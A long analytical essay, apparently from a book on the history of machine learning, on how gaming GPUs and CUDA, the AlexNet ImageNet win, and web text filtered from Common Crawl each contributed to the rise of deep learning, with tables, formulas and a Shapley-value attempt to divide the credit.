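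In 2005, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard trained a neural network on a graphics card, as reported in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*. Dave Steinkraus and Patrice Simard were at Microsoft Research, where training a handwriting recogniser could take more than three weeks, depending on the language. The paper is scathing about hardware designed specially for machine learning, which it describes as expensive, unreliable, poorly documented and obsolete within a few years. Researchers who used such a machine also couldn't share their results with anyone who didn't own one. One of the three had run into these problems several times. A high-end graphics card cost $200 to $500, and the next generation would run the same program faster.

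They trained a two-layer network to recognise handwritten digits, using about twenty different shaders. A shader's calculation for one pixel couldn't use intermediate results from another, so adding up a long row of products took several rounds of drawing, each of which shortened the row. Reading results back from the card was also very slow, so the team kept the weights on the card throughout and sent over the digits in groups of 1,000.

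The table compares training speeds with those of the team's own basic CPU program. "Hidden units" are the units between the network's input and output.

| Hidden units | CPU with Intel's tuned library | Nvidia GeForce 6800 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.1 times as fast | 1.3 times as fast |
| 600 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 3.3 |

The speed-up of over three times claimed in the abstract is correct relative to the basic program. Compared with Intel's library, the graphics card was one and a half times as fast on the largest network and slower on the smallest. Given these results, researchers had little reason to learn shader programming, except that graphics cards were improving faster than CPUs.

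A rival card from ATI ran the largest network seven times as fast as the basic program, but the trained network made about twice as many errors. The card calculated with 24-bit numbers, which were precise enough for colours. Training repeatedly adds tiny corrections to each weight, and rounding at that precision loses too much of each correction. This problem is typical of hardware made for another purpose, since ATI had no reason to design its card for training neural networks.

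Steinkraus and his co-authors also considered other learning methods, including support vector machines, which were then more fashionable than neural networks. They rejected these methods for needing too much access to memory. Three years later, Catanzaro's *Fast Support Vector Machine Training and Classification on Graphics Processors* reported training support vector machines on a GPU 9 to 35 times faster than a standard program did on a CPU. GPUs helped neural networks' main rival too, so faster arithmetic alone can't explain why neural networks later overtook them.

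### Brook and CUDA

Ian Buck, the second author of the 2005 paper, came from computer graphics. Much of his doctoral work at Stanford aimed to let programmers use graphics cards without having to present their calculations as graphics. In *Brook for GPUs*, Buck, Foley and colleagues (2004) extended the programming language C so that a programmer could apply one operation to a whole collection of numbers, and wrote a compiler and supporting software to run such programs on a graphics card. KubeDojo's *The Graphics Hack*, a secondary account, describes this as a change of vocabulary, in which textures became "streams" of data and shaders became "kernels". The change mattered because a physicist could now think about the calculation without first learning graphics programming.

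According to Buck's *Brook Specification v0.2*, Brook also encourages programmers to write programs that run well, by doing a lot of work on each piece of data and moving little of it around. His work on Merrimac, a Stanford supercomputer project, took the same approach. The Stanford University Graphics Lab listed three goals for Brook, none of them about machine learning: to demonstrate general-purpose programming on GPUs, to give developers a useful tool, and to study this style of programming.

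Buck was working at Nvidia by the time the 2005 paper came out. According to Peddie, the company concluded that year that few people would calculate on GPUs as long as they had to go through a graphics interface, and it invested in its own language. It introduced CUDA in 2006. In *Scalable Parallel Programming* (2008), Nickolls, Buck and colleagues wrote that the challenge was to develop ordinary software that would use more processor cores as chips gained them, much as 3D graphics programs already did.

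A CUDA programmer writes a *kernel*, a short program in a language close to C, and has the card run thousands of copies of it. Each running copy is a *thread*. The threads are numbered, so the programmer can assign each one a different entry of a matrix. Threads come in groups called *blocks*. All the threads of a block run on the same small cluster of cores and can exchange data through a *shared memory*, which is very fast but held only 16 kilobytes on the cards of 2009. All other data sits in the card's much larger and slower *global memory*.

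CUDA lets the threads in a block reduce reads from global memory by sharing data through shared memory, which pixel shaders could not do. To multiply a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of weights by a matrix of inputs of the same size, a programmer might use one thread for each of the million entries in the result. If every thread fetched its own row of weights and column of inputs, the card would read two billion numbers from global memory. Most of these reads would be repeats, since all the entries in one row of the result use the same row of weights. If each block instead computes a ten by ten square of entries, its hundred threads need only ten rows and ten columns between them. They copy these into shared memory a piece at a time and all use the copy, so the card reads 200 million numbers from global memory, a tenth as many.

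CUDA's thread blocks work independently, so it doesn't matter how many of them run at once. *Scalable Parallel Programming with CUDA* (Nickolls, 2008) lists Nvidia chips with 32, 128 and 240 cores. The same program could run on all of them, so a researcher who bought a card with more cores could run it faster without rewriting it.

CUDA spared its users the textures and rectangles, but they still had to think about where their data was. Raina and colleagues found that multiplying two matrices of this size took about 20 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent moving numbers to and from the card. (They put the share spent on calculation at 0.5%. This must be too low, because each of the card's 240 cores would have had to do more than 80 billion operations a second. Their advice to move data rarely and in large batches was sound all the same.)

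### A hundred million weights

Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng, machine learning researchers at Stanford, wanted to train networks with 100 million weights. The deep belief networks in four recent papers had between 1.6 and 3.8 million.

A deep belief network learns from pictures without labels, one layer at a time. For every weight, the program compares two averages:

$$w_{ij} \leftarrow w_{ij} + \eta\left(\langle x_i h_j\rangle_{\text{data}} - \langle x_i h_j\rangle_{\text{sample}}\right)$$

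Here $x_i$ is an input, such as the brightness of a pixel, $h_j$ is the output of a unit, and $\eta$ is the size of the step. The first average measures how strongly the input and output go together for real pictures. The second measures the same for pictures the network generates from its current weights. If they go together more strongly in the real pictures, the weight rises. Training therefore pushes the network towards generating pictures that resemble the real ones. Both averages come from matrix multiplications, which suits a GPU.

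The Stanford team kept all the weights on the card during training and sent the pictures over in large chunks. For the steps that a ready-made matrix library didn't cover, each block took one picture and each thread took one number in it. The card was a GeForce GTX 280 with one gigabyte of memory. For comparison they used a dual-core CPU with the faster of two highly optimised libraries, which was a much fairer test than setting the card against a basic program. These are their times for training one layer on a million small patches of photographs:

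| Weights in the layer | CPU | GPU | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 12.9 |
| 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16.2 |
| 37 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68.0 |
| 45 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 72.6 |

Raina and his co-authors attributed the larger speed-ups to the GPU's efficiency with big matrices, but their timings suggest that the CPU's slowdown mattered more. Between the second and third rows, the number of weights grows about ninefold. The GPU took 7.5 times as long, roughly in proportion, while the CPU took 31 times as long. The speed-up of 70 is therefore partly due to the CPU's poor performance.

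The 70-fold speedup also does not apply to the network of nearly 100 million weights. Each group of units in that network took input from only one patch of the image, so the matrices were smaller, and the GPU was nine to ten times as fast as the CPU on two networks of this type. Even so, training the big network took about a day instead of several weeks, so a researcher could see what was wrong with a design and try another one the next morning.

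The paper also covers *sparse coding*, which describes each picture as a combination of a few building blocks out of many. The existing procedure was hard to run in parallel, so the team devised another. Each thread finds the best value for one number while holding the rest fixed, and the program then moves all the numbers part of the way towards those values. On the GPU, this ran 5 to 15 times faster than the older procedure on the CPU. The new procedure is a method of learning, so it counts as an idea. It came from insiders trying to use an outside resource. DARPA and the Office of Naval Research, which had also helped pay for WordNet, supported the work.

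Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto used CUDA to train a speech recognition network in the same year. According to Understanding AI, he then emailed Nvidia to say he had just told a thousand machine-learning researchers to buy its cards, and asked for a free one, but Nvidia refused. Three years later, his students trained AlexNet on two Nvidia gaming cards.

### Who paid, and for what

People who bought graphics cards to play games unknowingly paid for most of the development of these chips. Their purchases gave Nvidia and ATI a reason to build faster parallel chips every year, and high sales kept prices down. Buck's doctoral thesis, *Stream computing on graphics hardware* (2006), gave the peak speed of a graphics processor costing a few hundred dollars as over 60 billion operations a second. Other game hardware was cheap for the same reason. In *Implementing NN on GPU*, Gauntt (2010) compared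 a cluster of 64 PlayStation 2 consoles at the University of Illinois with ordinary Pentium processors. He estimated that the consoles cost $39 per billion operations per second and the Pentiums $312.

Gamers did not need CUDA, and Nvidia was spending its own money on a market that barely existed. It intended CUDA for scientists and engineers, who were also the first users. Garland, Le Grand and colleagues (2008) surveyed early projects, and their co-authors came from a physics laboratory, a maker of medical scanners and the oil company Hess. According to Peddie, Nvidia also helped hundreds of universities offer courses in CUDA.

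Investors were unimpressed. Understanding AI quotes a New Yorker article in which a podcast host describes many billions going into "an obscure corner of academic and scientific computing". By the end of 2008 Nvidia's share price had fallen by 70%. The financial crisis must explain much of that fall, but CUDA downloads were discouraging too. They peaked in 2009 and were still declining three years later, shortly before CUDA proved its value. Board members worried that the low share price would attract corporate raiders.

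If Nvidia had given up on CUDA, someone else would probably have filled the gap fairly soon. Oh and Jung and the Microsoft team had managed with shaders alone. Other researchers from Stanford founded a company, PeakStream, to sell software for calculating on GPUs, with support from Nvidia's competitor AMD, and Google bought it in 2007. Apple later developed OpenCL, which does a similar job on chips from any manufacturer. The chips would have been much harder to replace. Without games, somebody would have had to pay for generations of parallel processors before there was a market for them. There is therefore a stronger case that the gaming GPU was decisive than that CUDA was, though CUDA surely saved some time.

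### How far outside Nvidia was

CUDA is hard to classify as an outside contribution. Jensen Huang was not planning for neural networks, but at least one of the people behind CUDA, Buck, knew from experience that graphics chips could train them. He had co-written a paper on training neural networks before CUDA came out, and his work on the subject began even earlier. A Microsoft patent application, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard's *System and method for accelerating and optimizing the processing of machine learning*, claims priority from December 2003, before Brook was published.

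It seems fairer to classify CUDA by what Nvidia built it for, which makes it an outside by-product resource, than by whether anyone involved had done machine-learning research. The second test would exclude CUDA, because at least one Nvidia engineer, Buck, had worked on the 2005 paper. But he most likely contributed his knowledge of graphics hardware, since Simard and Steinkraus had the handwriting problem, and the known aims of both Brook and CUDA were general. His experience with machine learning may still have helped, because trying to add up a row of products by drawing triangles gives an engineer a good idea of what a better tool should do.

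### Chips for learning

After 2012, Nvidia began deliberately designing for neural networks. In 2014 it released cuDNN, a library of ready-made routines for the most common operations in a network. Laboratories no longer had to write and tune their own kernels for these operations, so Nvidia had taken over much of the work of adapting graphics chips to machine learning.

Peddie (2025), in *What Started as a Pixel Pusher Became the Heart of AI*, describes how Nvidia's Pascal generation added *mixed precision*, which speeds up training by using 16-bit numbers where it can. Those are even shorter than the 24-bit numbers that had spoiled training on the ATI card in 2005, so mixed precision multiplies in short numbers but keeps the running totals in longer ones, so that small corrections aren't lost. The next generation, Volta, introduced *tensor cores*, circuits built for the matrix multiplication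 that Oh and Jung had to present to their card as a rectangle in 2004. A tensor core multiplies two small matrices and adds the product to a third in a single operation.

Google designed the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) from scratch for neural networks and had it working in its data centres by 2015. The first version only ran trained networks, while later ones could also train them. Steinkraus and his co-authors had warned against this sort of dedicated hardware ten years earlier. Their objections applied less to Google, which had enough work of its own to keep the chips busy and could write the software itself. By 2025, Peddie counted 138 companies making or designing processors for AI.

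Games now benefit from machine learning in return, as tensor cores in home graphics cards fill in missing pixels and generate extra frames.

### Nvidia's business in 2026

Machine-learning researchers adopted GPUs before the chips' main market shifted away from gaming. In December 2017, five years after AlexNet, Peddie wrote that gaming was still the largest use of GPUs. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, of which $107.6 billion, or 93%, came from data centres. The other $8.2 billion came from a division called Edge Computing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). This breakdown doesn't list gaming separately. If game cards fall under Edge Computing, as seems likely, they bring in at most 7% of revenue. Nvidia also divides its sales into computing and graphics,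 and graphics accounts for $9.8 billion, or about 8%.

The quarter's profit was $65.3 billion, more than six times the company's market value in 2012. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) notes that these were the first results since Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November.

Nvidia has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, whose website many researchers use to publish and download models and datasets. According to Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka rüzgarı sürüyor* (2026), the company's stated aim is to make AI more open and accessible. Nvidia is no longer an outsider to machine learning, whether or not it was one in 2006. After the purchase, it would both supply most of the field's hardware and own the site where much of the field shares its work, so researchers who use other makers' chips have reason to watch how it treats them.

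## The 2012 ImageNet contest and what each ingredient contributed

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the third ImageNet contest by about ten percentage points with a deep neural network. They called their entry SuperVision, but most people now call the network AlexNet.

The organisers ranked programs by *top-5 error*. A program could name five categories for each test image, and it made an error if the image's label was not among them. These are the best results of the five leading teams, from ImageNet's official list:

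| Team | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| Toronto, with extra training pictures | 15.3% |
| Toronto, with the contest's pictures only | 16.4% |
| Tokyo | 26.2% |
| Oxford | 27.0% |
| Xerox and INRIA | 27.1% |
| Amsterdam | 29.6% |

Toronto reached its usually quoted error rate of 15.3% by averaging seven networks, two of which had first been trained on the whole of ImageNet. Averaging five networks trained only on the contest's images gave 16.4%, and a single network had an error rate of 18.2%. Tokyo also combined several classifiers, so the fairest comparison is between Toronto's 16.4% and Tokyo's 26.2%, a gap of 9.8 points. In the organisers' analysis on ImageNet's website, AlexNet did better than Tokyo's program in nearly every category.

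### An old design, a thousand times larger

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with eight layers, 650,000 units and 60 million weights. The first five layers are convolutional. The first layer slides 96 filters across a colour picture 224 pixels wide and high, four pixels at a time. Each filter covers a square of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so it has 363 weights. At each position, the filter multiplies its weights by the 363 pixel values it covers and adds up the products. The total is high where the picture matches the filter's pattern. Training, rather than hand design, turned the filters into detectors for edges at various angles and for blobs of colour.

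The later convolutional layers detect patterns in the outputs of the earlier ones. In between, *pooling* steps shrink the data by summarising each small neighbourhood of outputs as one number. Three fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the layer below, then turn the result into scores for the 1,000 categories.

The first layer has 290,400 units. If each had its own 363 weights, that layer alone would need 105 million of them, but because every position in the picture shares the same filters, it needs only about 35,000. The published sizes of the layers give this breakdown:

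| Layers | Weights | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Five convolutional layers | 2.3 million | 4% |
| First fully connected layer | 37.7 million | 62% |
| Other two fully connected layers | 20.9 million | 34% |

Understanding AI compares AlexNet with a document-reading network that Yann LeCun described in 1998. LeCun's network had seven layers and 60,000 weights. AlexNet was one layer deeper and a thousand times larger, but the two architectures otherwise differed little.

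The network was too large for the three gigabytes of memory on one Nvidia GTX 580, a gaming card, so the team used two and put half of each convolutional layer's filters on each. The third layer and the fully connected layers took input from both cards, while filters in the fourth and fifth layers took it only from the card they were on, which limited how much data had to cross. Training took five to six days, during which the program went through the 1.2 million pictures about 90 times in batches of 128. That comes to some 840,000 weight updates, or nearly two a second. The team also wrote its own fast GPU code for convolution and gave it away, so insiders again did the work of adapting a gaming card to this job.

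### What was new in the method

Older networks usually passed each unit's sum through an S-shaped curve. The curve is almost flat at both ends, so when a sum is large the gradient is close to zero and the weights hardly change. AlexNet used *rectified linear units*, which replace negative sums with zero and leave positive sums unchanged, so the slope is 1 for any positive sum. In the team's test on a small four-layer network, rectified units reached the same training error six times faster than the older units. If that ratio held for AlexNet, training with the older units would have taken more than a month instead of six days, so the change sped up training about as much as a graphics card six times as fast would have.

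The team's other main worry was overfitting. A label that picks one of 1,000 categories carries about 10 bits of information, so 1.2 million labels carry about 12 million bits, or a fifth of a bit for each weight. A network with so many weights relative to its labels can memorise its training pictures. One remedy was *dropout*, which switches off each unit in two of the fully connected layers with probability one half at every training step, so that no unit can rely on particular others. Dropout roughly doubled the number of steps.

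The other remedy was *data augmentation*, making extra training examples by altering existing ones. The program shrank each picture to 256 by 256 pixels, cut out random squares of 224 by 224, and mirrored some of them. This gives 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 versions of each picture. The versions are so similar that they help far less than 2,048 new photographs would, but making them didn't slow training, because the computer's ordinary processor did it while the GPUs worked on the previous batch. The program also varied the colours slightly.

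All of this had precedents in work by machine-learning researchers. Hinton and Vinod Nair had published on rectified units in 2010, and Hinton's group introduced dropout in 2012. For data augmentation, the AlexNet team cited earlier work, including a 2003 paper by Simard and Steinkraus, the Microsoft researchers who later trained a network on a graphics card.

### The team's own measurements

Krizhevsky and colleagues compared versions of the program with and without several parts of the design to measure what each part contributed. The table gives the reduction in error in percentage points. *Top-1 error* is the share of images for which the program's first guess is wrong.

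| Part of the design | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Two cards, instead of one with half the filters in most layers | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Rescaling each output by its neighbours' outputs | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Averaging the answers for ten crops of each test image | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Overlapping pooling neighbourhoods | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Varying the colours | over 1 | not given |
| Any one of the middle convolutional layers | about 2 | not given |

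Toronto would have won without the second card. Its single network's error would have risen by 1.2 points, from 18.2% to 19.4%, which is still almost seven points lower than Tokyo's. Depth mattered more than the number of weights it added would suggest, as the middle convolutional layers each hold only 0.5% to 1.5% of the weights.

The table omits the parts that probably mattered most. The team reported only that removing dropout or the random crops led to "substantial" overfitting, and that rectified units sped up training. They also didn't train AlexNet on a fraction of the pictures, which would have been the obvious way to measure what ImageNet contributed. The closest comparison is with a network trained first on the full collection of 15 million pictures and then on the contest's. Its error rate was 16.6%, against 18.2% for the network trained only on the contest's pictures. Twelve times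 as many pictures therefore lowered the error rate by at most 1.6 points, and some of that may be due to an extra layer in the larger network. The first million pictures may have helped more.

To find out whether an input was necessary, it is more useful to look at people who had to do without it.

### ImageNet without a deep network

The winners of 2010 and 2011 had the same kind of training data as Toronto, but their method learns much less from it. A program first describes many small patches of the picture with formulas that researchers designed by hand, such as measures of how strongly the edges run in each direction. It then combines these descriptions into one long list of numbers (about 270,000 in Oxford's 2012 entry, half for shapes and half for colours). A support vector machine learns how to weigh the numbers for each category. The labels influence only this last step, so a million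 more labels can't improve the descriptions of the patches.

Year-to-year comparisons of the winners are unreliable because the categories changed. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the organisers replaced 321 categories in 2011 and another 90 in 2012, the latter with dog breeds. Xerox's team won in 2011 with an error rate of 25.8%, but its error rate rose to 27.1% in 2012, even though the team said it had improved its training method. The added dog breeds may well explain the increase.

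The 2010 test images avoid this problem because the organisers released the labels, so anyone could use them later. The 2010 winner had an error rate of 28.2% on those images. By the time the Toronto team wrote its paper two years later, work on hand-designed features had lowered the best published error rate by 2.5 points, to 25.7%. AlexNet's change of method lowered it by another 8.7 points, to 17.0%.

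In 2011 the University of Amsterdam used a GPU to train a support vector machine on ImageNet, and won a separate task in which programs also had to draw a box around the object. Its error was 42.5%. Toronto won the same task in 2012 with an error of 34.2%, using only the contest's pictures and a relatively weak technique for placing the boxes. The categories differ somewhat between the two years, but a faster chip clearly hadn't been enough to make the older method competitive.

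### Deep networks and GPUs without ImageNet

In February 2012, eight months before Krizhevsky presented AlexNet at a conference in Florence, *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reported record results from deep convolutional networks trained on graphics cards. The researchers trained several networks on differently processed versions of the images and averaged the networks' predictions. This method came close to human accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and made half as many errors as people on a set of traffic signs.

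So even without ImageNet, a deep network on a GPU could already beat every rival on a narrow task. Traffic signs are flat and follow official designs, so tens of thousands of examples cover them fairly well, whereas dogs vary much more in shape. The result from Cireşan and his colleagues therefore weakens the claim that ImageNet made deep learning work, but not the more modest claim that it made deep learning work on ordinary photographs.

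ImageNet also got vision researchers to pay attention to neural networks. Many of them regarded MNIST as a toy problem, and a leading vision conference had recently rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. A network that had beaten the field's methods on its own test was harder to dismiss. The following year, the vast majority of contest entries used deep convolutional networks.

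### Sixteen thousand processor cores

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) at Google and Stanford trained a network with a billion weights without GPUs. They used 1,000 ordinary machines, with 16,000 processor cores in total, for three days. This weight count is not comparable with AlexNet's 60 million, because the network didn't share weights between positions. The team divided each copy of the network among 169 machines and ran five copies on different portions of the data. Central servers collected the weight adjustments from all five.

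The training data was ten million unlabeled frames, each from a different YouTube video. The network learned to reproduce each frame from its own internal outputs, under a penalty that kept most of those outputs small. After training, one unit responded to faces and another to cats. Used as a face detector, the face unit was right 81.7% of the time on a test in which always answering "no" scores 64.8%.

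The unlabelled frames gave the network a better start, but the team still needed ImageNet's labels for ordinary object recognition. After further training on those labels, the network classified 15.8% of pictures correctly across 22,000 categories, a 70% improvement on the previous best.

Processors could thus replace GPUs, but doing so was expensive. *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (Dean, Corrado and colleagues, 2012) describes DistBelief, the software Google designed for clusters of thousands of machines. Few universities had such clusters. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) then trained a network of the same type and size in a couple of days on three machines, each with four GTX 680 gaming cards. With 16 machines they trained one with 11 billion weights. The Register's *Google Brain king slashes cost of AI gear* (2013) presented this as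 helpful to institutions with little money.

Twelve cards for 16,000 cores makes about 1,300 cores per card, but the chips don't deserve all the credit. If each machine had kept its own copy of a large network, sending the weights over an ordinary connection would have taken at least eight seconds, while the cards needed only milliseconds to compute a gradient. Coates's team divided the network among the cards instead and linked the machines with InfiniBand, a much faster connection common in supercomputers. They also altered the network so that groups of units looked at the same part of the picture, which turned the work into ordinary matrix multiplication. Their first program had run at 300 billion operations a second per card, and the new one reached 885 billion for the same calculation. (One of the six authors, Bryan Catanzaro, worked for Nvidia. Andrew Ng was an author of this paper,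 of Google's, and of the 2009 paper with Raina, so he had backed both kinds of hardware.)

### Dividing the credit

Suppose that Toronto's lead of 9.8 points needed data, hardware and method, and that without any one of them the lead would have been zero. The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for sharing out such a gain. Imagine the inputs arriving one at a time, credit each with whatever it adds on arrival, and average over every possible order:

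$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[v(\text{inputs before } i \text{, plus } i) - v(\text{inputs before } i)\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs and $v$ is the gain that a set of inputs produces. Three inputs can be added in six orders. In each order, the first two add nothing and the last adds 9.8 points. Each input comes last in two of the six orders, so each gets a third of the credit, or about 3.3 points.

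Another rule is to give all the credit to whoever supplied the last ingredient to arrive. Convolutional networks date from the 1980s, CUDA from 2006 and ImageNet from 2009, so Li's team gets all 9.8 points. Krizhevsky and his co-authors partly support this view in an epilogue they added when the paper was reprinted in 2017. They call ImageNet the "essential missing ingredient", though they also give much of the credit to the pioneers of convolutional networks. But the result depends on which version of each ingredient one dates. The GTX 580 went on sale in late 2010, so dating the hardware from then would give Nvidia the points, unless one also counts dropout, which appeared in 2012 and would give them to Hinton's group.

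Shapley's rule has a similar weakness, since the credit it assigns for the same history depends on how finely one divides the inputs. If one replaces "data" with WordNet, the web's photographs, Mechanical Turk and the sorting by Li's team, and treats each as necessary, there are six inputs and each gets a sixth of the credit. Outsiders then get two thirds, for WordNet, the photographs, Mechanical Turk and the GPU. They get only one third, for the GPU, if ImageNet counts as a single contribution from inside the field.

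The shares also stop being equal if one input has a partial substitute. Suppose a smaller network on ordinary processors would have achieved half the lead. That figure is invented, since nobody ran this experiment. The GPU then adds 4.9 points in the two orders where it comes last and nothing in the others, so its share drops to 1.6 points, while data and method get 4.1 each. The GPU's share depends entirely on a guess about what people would have done without it.

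### How much later?

It is more informative to ask how long the advance would have taken without each input, though that also involves guesswork.

The Toronto team gave no timings for an ordinary processor. Understanding AI puts the GPUs' speedup in the hundreds, but Raina and colleagues had measured between nine and about seventy times on other networks. Training one AlexNet would have taken eight weeks on hardware ten times slower and over a year on hardware seventy times slower, and the team had to train many versions. If processors doubled in speed every two years, a small laboratory would have waited nearly seven years for a tenfold gain and twelve for a seventyfold one, but Google had no need to wait. GPUs were therefore decisive for Toronto and for universities generally. Without them, the field as a whole might have lost only a year or two if Google had trained a convolutional network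 on ImageNet with its own machines.

ImageNet would have been harder to replace. No company or laboratory is known to have had a comparable collection. LabelMe had only hundreds of thousands of images, though they were carefully annotated, and nobody had sorted the images in the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset. Building a replacement would have taken years of work that most researchers thought pointless. Meanwhile, neural networks would have kept outperforming other methods at recognizing digits and traffic signs, which might have persuaded somebody to build a larger dataset sooner.

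Convolutional networks were also decisive, judging by how little older methods improved in two years with ImageNet. The case is much weaker for rectified units or dropout individually, because without one of them the team could have trained for longer or used a smaller network and still won by several percentage points. Better methods and faster chips later cut errors much further, although the contest's training pictures stayed the same after 2012. *ResNet*, a much deeper convolutional network, lowered the winning error rate to 3.57% in 2015, below the 5% or so that a trained person achieves. By 2017 the winning rate was 2.25%, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), or about a seventh of AlexNet's.

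## Web text collected for other purposes, 2007 to 2026

Unlike ImageNet's photographs, text needs no labelling, so anyone with enough of it and enough computing power can train a language model. By 2020 most of the text used for training came from the web, and outsiders to machine learning had supplied it. Ordinary people and companies wrote pages for others to read, and Common Crawl, a small California nonprofit, copied some of those pages into a free archive. Laboratories then discarded most of the archive and trained on the rest.

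### An archive for Google's would-be rivals

Gil Elbaz co-founded Applied Semantics, which developed the advertising software AdSense. Google bought the company in 2003, and Elbaz worked there until 2007. Baack's *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* quotes a later interview in which Elbaz said he left because he feared Google's enormous store of data would make it a "monopoly of innovation". In 2007 he founded Common Crawl to give startups and individuals the sort of data that only big search companies had. In 2008 he founded Factual, which cleaned and sold location data. Common Crawl's data was free, but users had to clean it themselves.

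Common Crawl deliberately left its data uncleaned. Its director told Baack in 2023 that a researcher who wants to measure hate speech in a country needs the data to include hateful pages. Common Crawl limited what it copied, partly to stay within fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. It rarely stores images or PDFs, and it copies only a sample of the pages on each site, so it has some Wikipedia articles but not all.

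Elbaz paid for all this himself, and around 2020 he was still Common Crawl's only funder. It had one employee, and Amazon's cloud service made the files available for free. Most of the users were researchers in various fields. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a report for the Mozilla Foundation, takes its title from a 2015 post on the engineering blog of the review site Yelp about how cheaply one could analyse the web with the archive. Common Crawl's director described it as "a sleepy project" for most of its first 15 years, though by 2023 over 8,000 research papers had cited it.

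In 2018, ten years after the first crawls, researchers trained one of the first language models to use Common Crawl text. Baack attributes the new demand for the archive to the transformer, the network design behind current language models, which benefits from very large amounts of varied text. Few machine learning researchers had a reason to download the archive before they had a method that could use so much text.

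### How the crawler picks pages

For years Common Crawl worked from lists of web addresses that companies donated, chiefly a search startup called blekko. As the donations dwindled, it automated the choice, and since 2017 it has ranked sites by *harmonic centrality*:

$$H(x)=\sum_{y\neq x}\frac{1}{d(y,x)}$$

Here $d(y,x)$ is the smallest number of links that lead from site $y$ to site $x$. A site that links directly to $x$ adds 1 to its score, a site two links away adds ½, and so on. A site scores 10 if ten obscure sites link to it and no sites link to those ten. Another site has only two direct links, but they come from popular sites that each have links from twenty different sites, so its score is 2 + 40 × ½ = 22. The crawler is more likely to visit sites with higher scores, and it takes more of their pages.

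The crawler also gives priority to addresses that are new or that it hasn't fetched for a while. In August 2023 it had 25 billion addresses to choose from but fetched only about three billion pages a month, because the director believed that lower-ranked pages would mostly add junk. About half of each month's addresses had been in an earlier crawl. Staff still step in by hand when the crawler gets stuck in a "domain park", a large group of interlinked spam pages.

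These choices had nothing to do with language models, but they determine what text a model can be trained on. A page that hardly anyone links to is unlikely to be included.

### From web page to training text

Laboratories differ in how they filter the archive, but most follow similar steps. A program extracts the text from a page's code, estimates which language it is in, and usually keeps only English. It then applies simple rules, commonly including one that keeps only lines ending in a punctuation mark, which removes menus and buttons. Google's filtered version, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), also drops any page that contains a word from a crowdsourced list of obscenities.

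What survives is still uneven, so many laboratories train a classifier to score each page for quality. OpenAI did this for GPT-3, the language model it published in 2020 and later adapted into ChatGPT. It gave the classifier examples of good text (linked web pages, Wikipedia and online books) and of ordinary text (raw Common Crawl). The classifier reduces a page to counts of its words, $x_1, x_2$ and so on, and computes

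$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots)}}$$

The training loop adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until good examples score near 1 and ordinary ones near 0. Words typical of the good examples get positive weights. The score is crude because it doesn't account for word order or whether a page is true.

OpenAI did not simply cut off everything below a certain score. For each page, its program drew a random number from a *Pareto distribution* (one in which large values are rare) and kept the page if the number exceeded $1-s$. With the settings OpenAI used, the chance of keeping a page works out as $1/(2-s)^9$:

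| Classifier's score | Chance of keeping the page |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 42% |
| 0.8 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 0 | 0.2% |

The randomness let in a few pages that looked nothing like the good examples. OpenAI chose the exponent of 9 to match the spread of the classifier's scores on the company's own collection of linked pages.

The last step removes duplicates, such as a news agency's story that appears on hundreds of sites. A billion pages make about 500 million billion pairs, far too many to compare. *MinHash* avoids this by giving every word a random number and recording only the smallest number on each page. For pages with word sets $A$ and $B$,

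$$P(\text{same smallest number})=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

which is the share of their combined vocabulary that both pages contain. OpenAI's program used ten such numbers per page. Two near-copies with 90% of their words in common would agree on about nine of the ten, while pages with 10% in common would agree on about one. The program can look up pages with matching numbers instead of comparing every pair. This shrank OpenAI's datasets by 10% on average.

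*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, gives the overall result. OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from the crawls of 2016 to 2019 and ended up with 570 gigabytes, or 1.3% of it. (The paper doesn't specify whether the 570 gigabytes are compressed too, but they hold about 400 billion tokens, which is only 1.4 bytes per token. Plain English text takes four or five, so they almost certainly are.)

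### Reddit votes as a measure of quality

The linked pages among the good examples came from WebText, a dataset that OpenAI had built for GPT-2, the previous model. Radford, Wu and colleagues describe it in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* as a collection of millions of web pages. They wanted pages that people had sorted, but paying people to sort the web would have cost far too much. Users of Reddit, a discussion site, were already doing something similar for free by posting links and voting on them, so the team took every page linked in a post with a score of at least three. They treat the score as a hint that other users found the link interesting, educational, "or just funny", in a passage quoted in service-science.info's *Annotated Bibliography Item*.

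OpenAI left Wikipedia out of WebText because it had a separate copy, according to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*. OpenAI later added ten more months of Reddit links to make WebText2, which contained 20.3 million documents and 96 gigabytes of text, as *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports.

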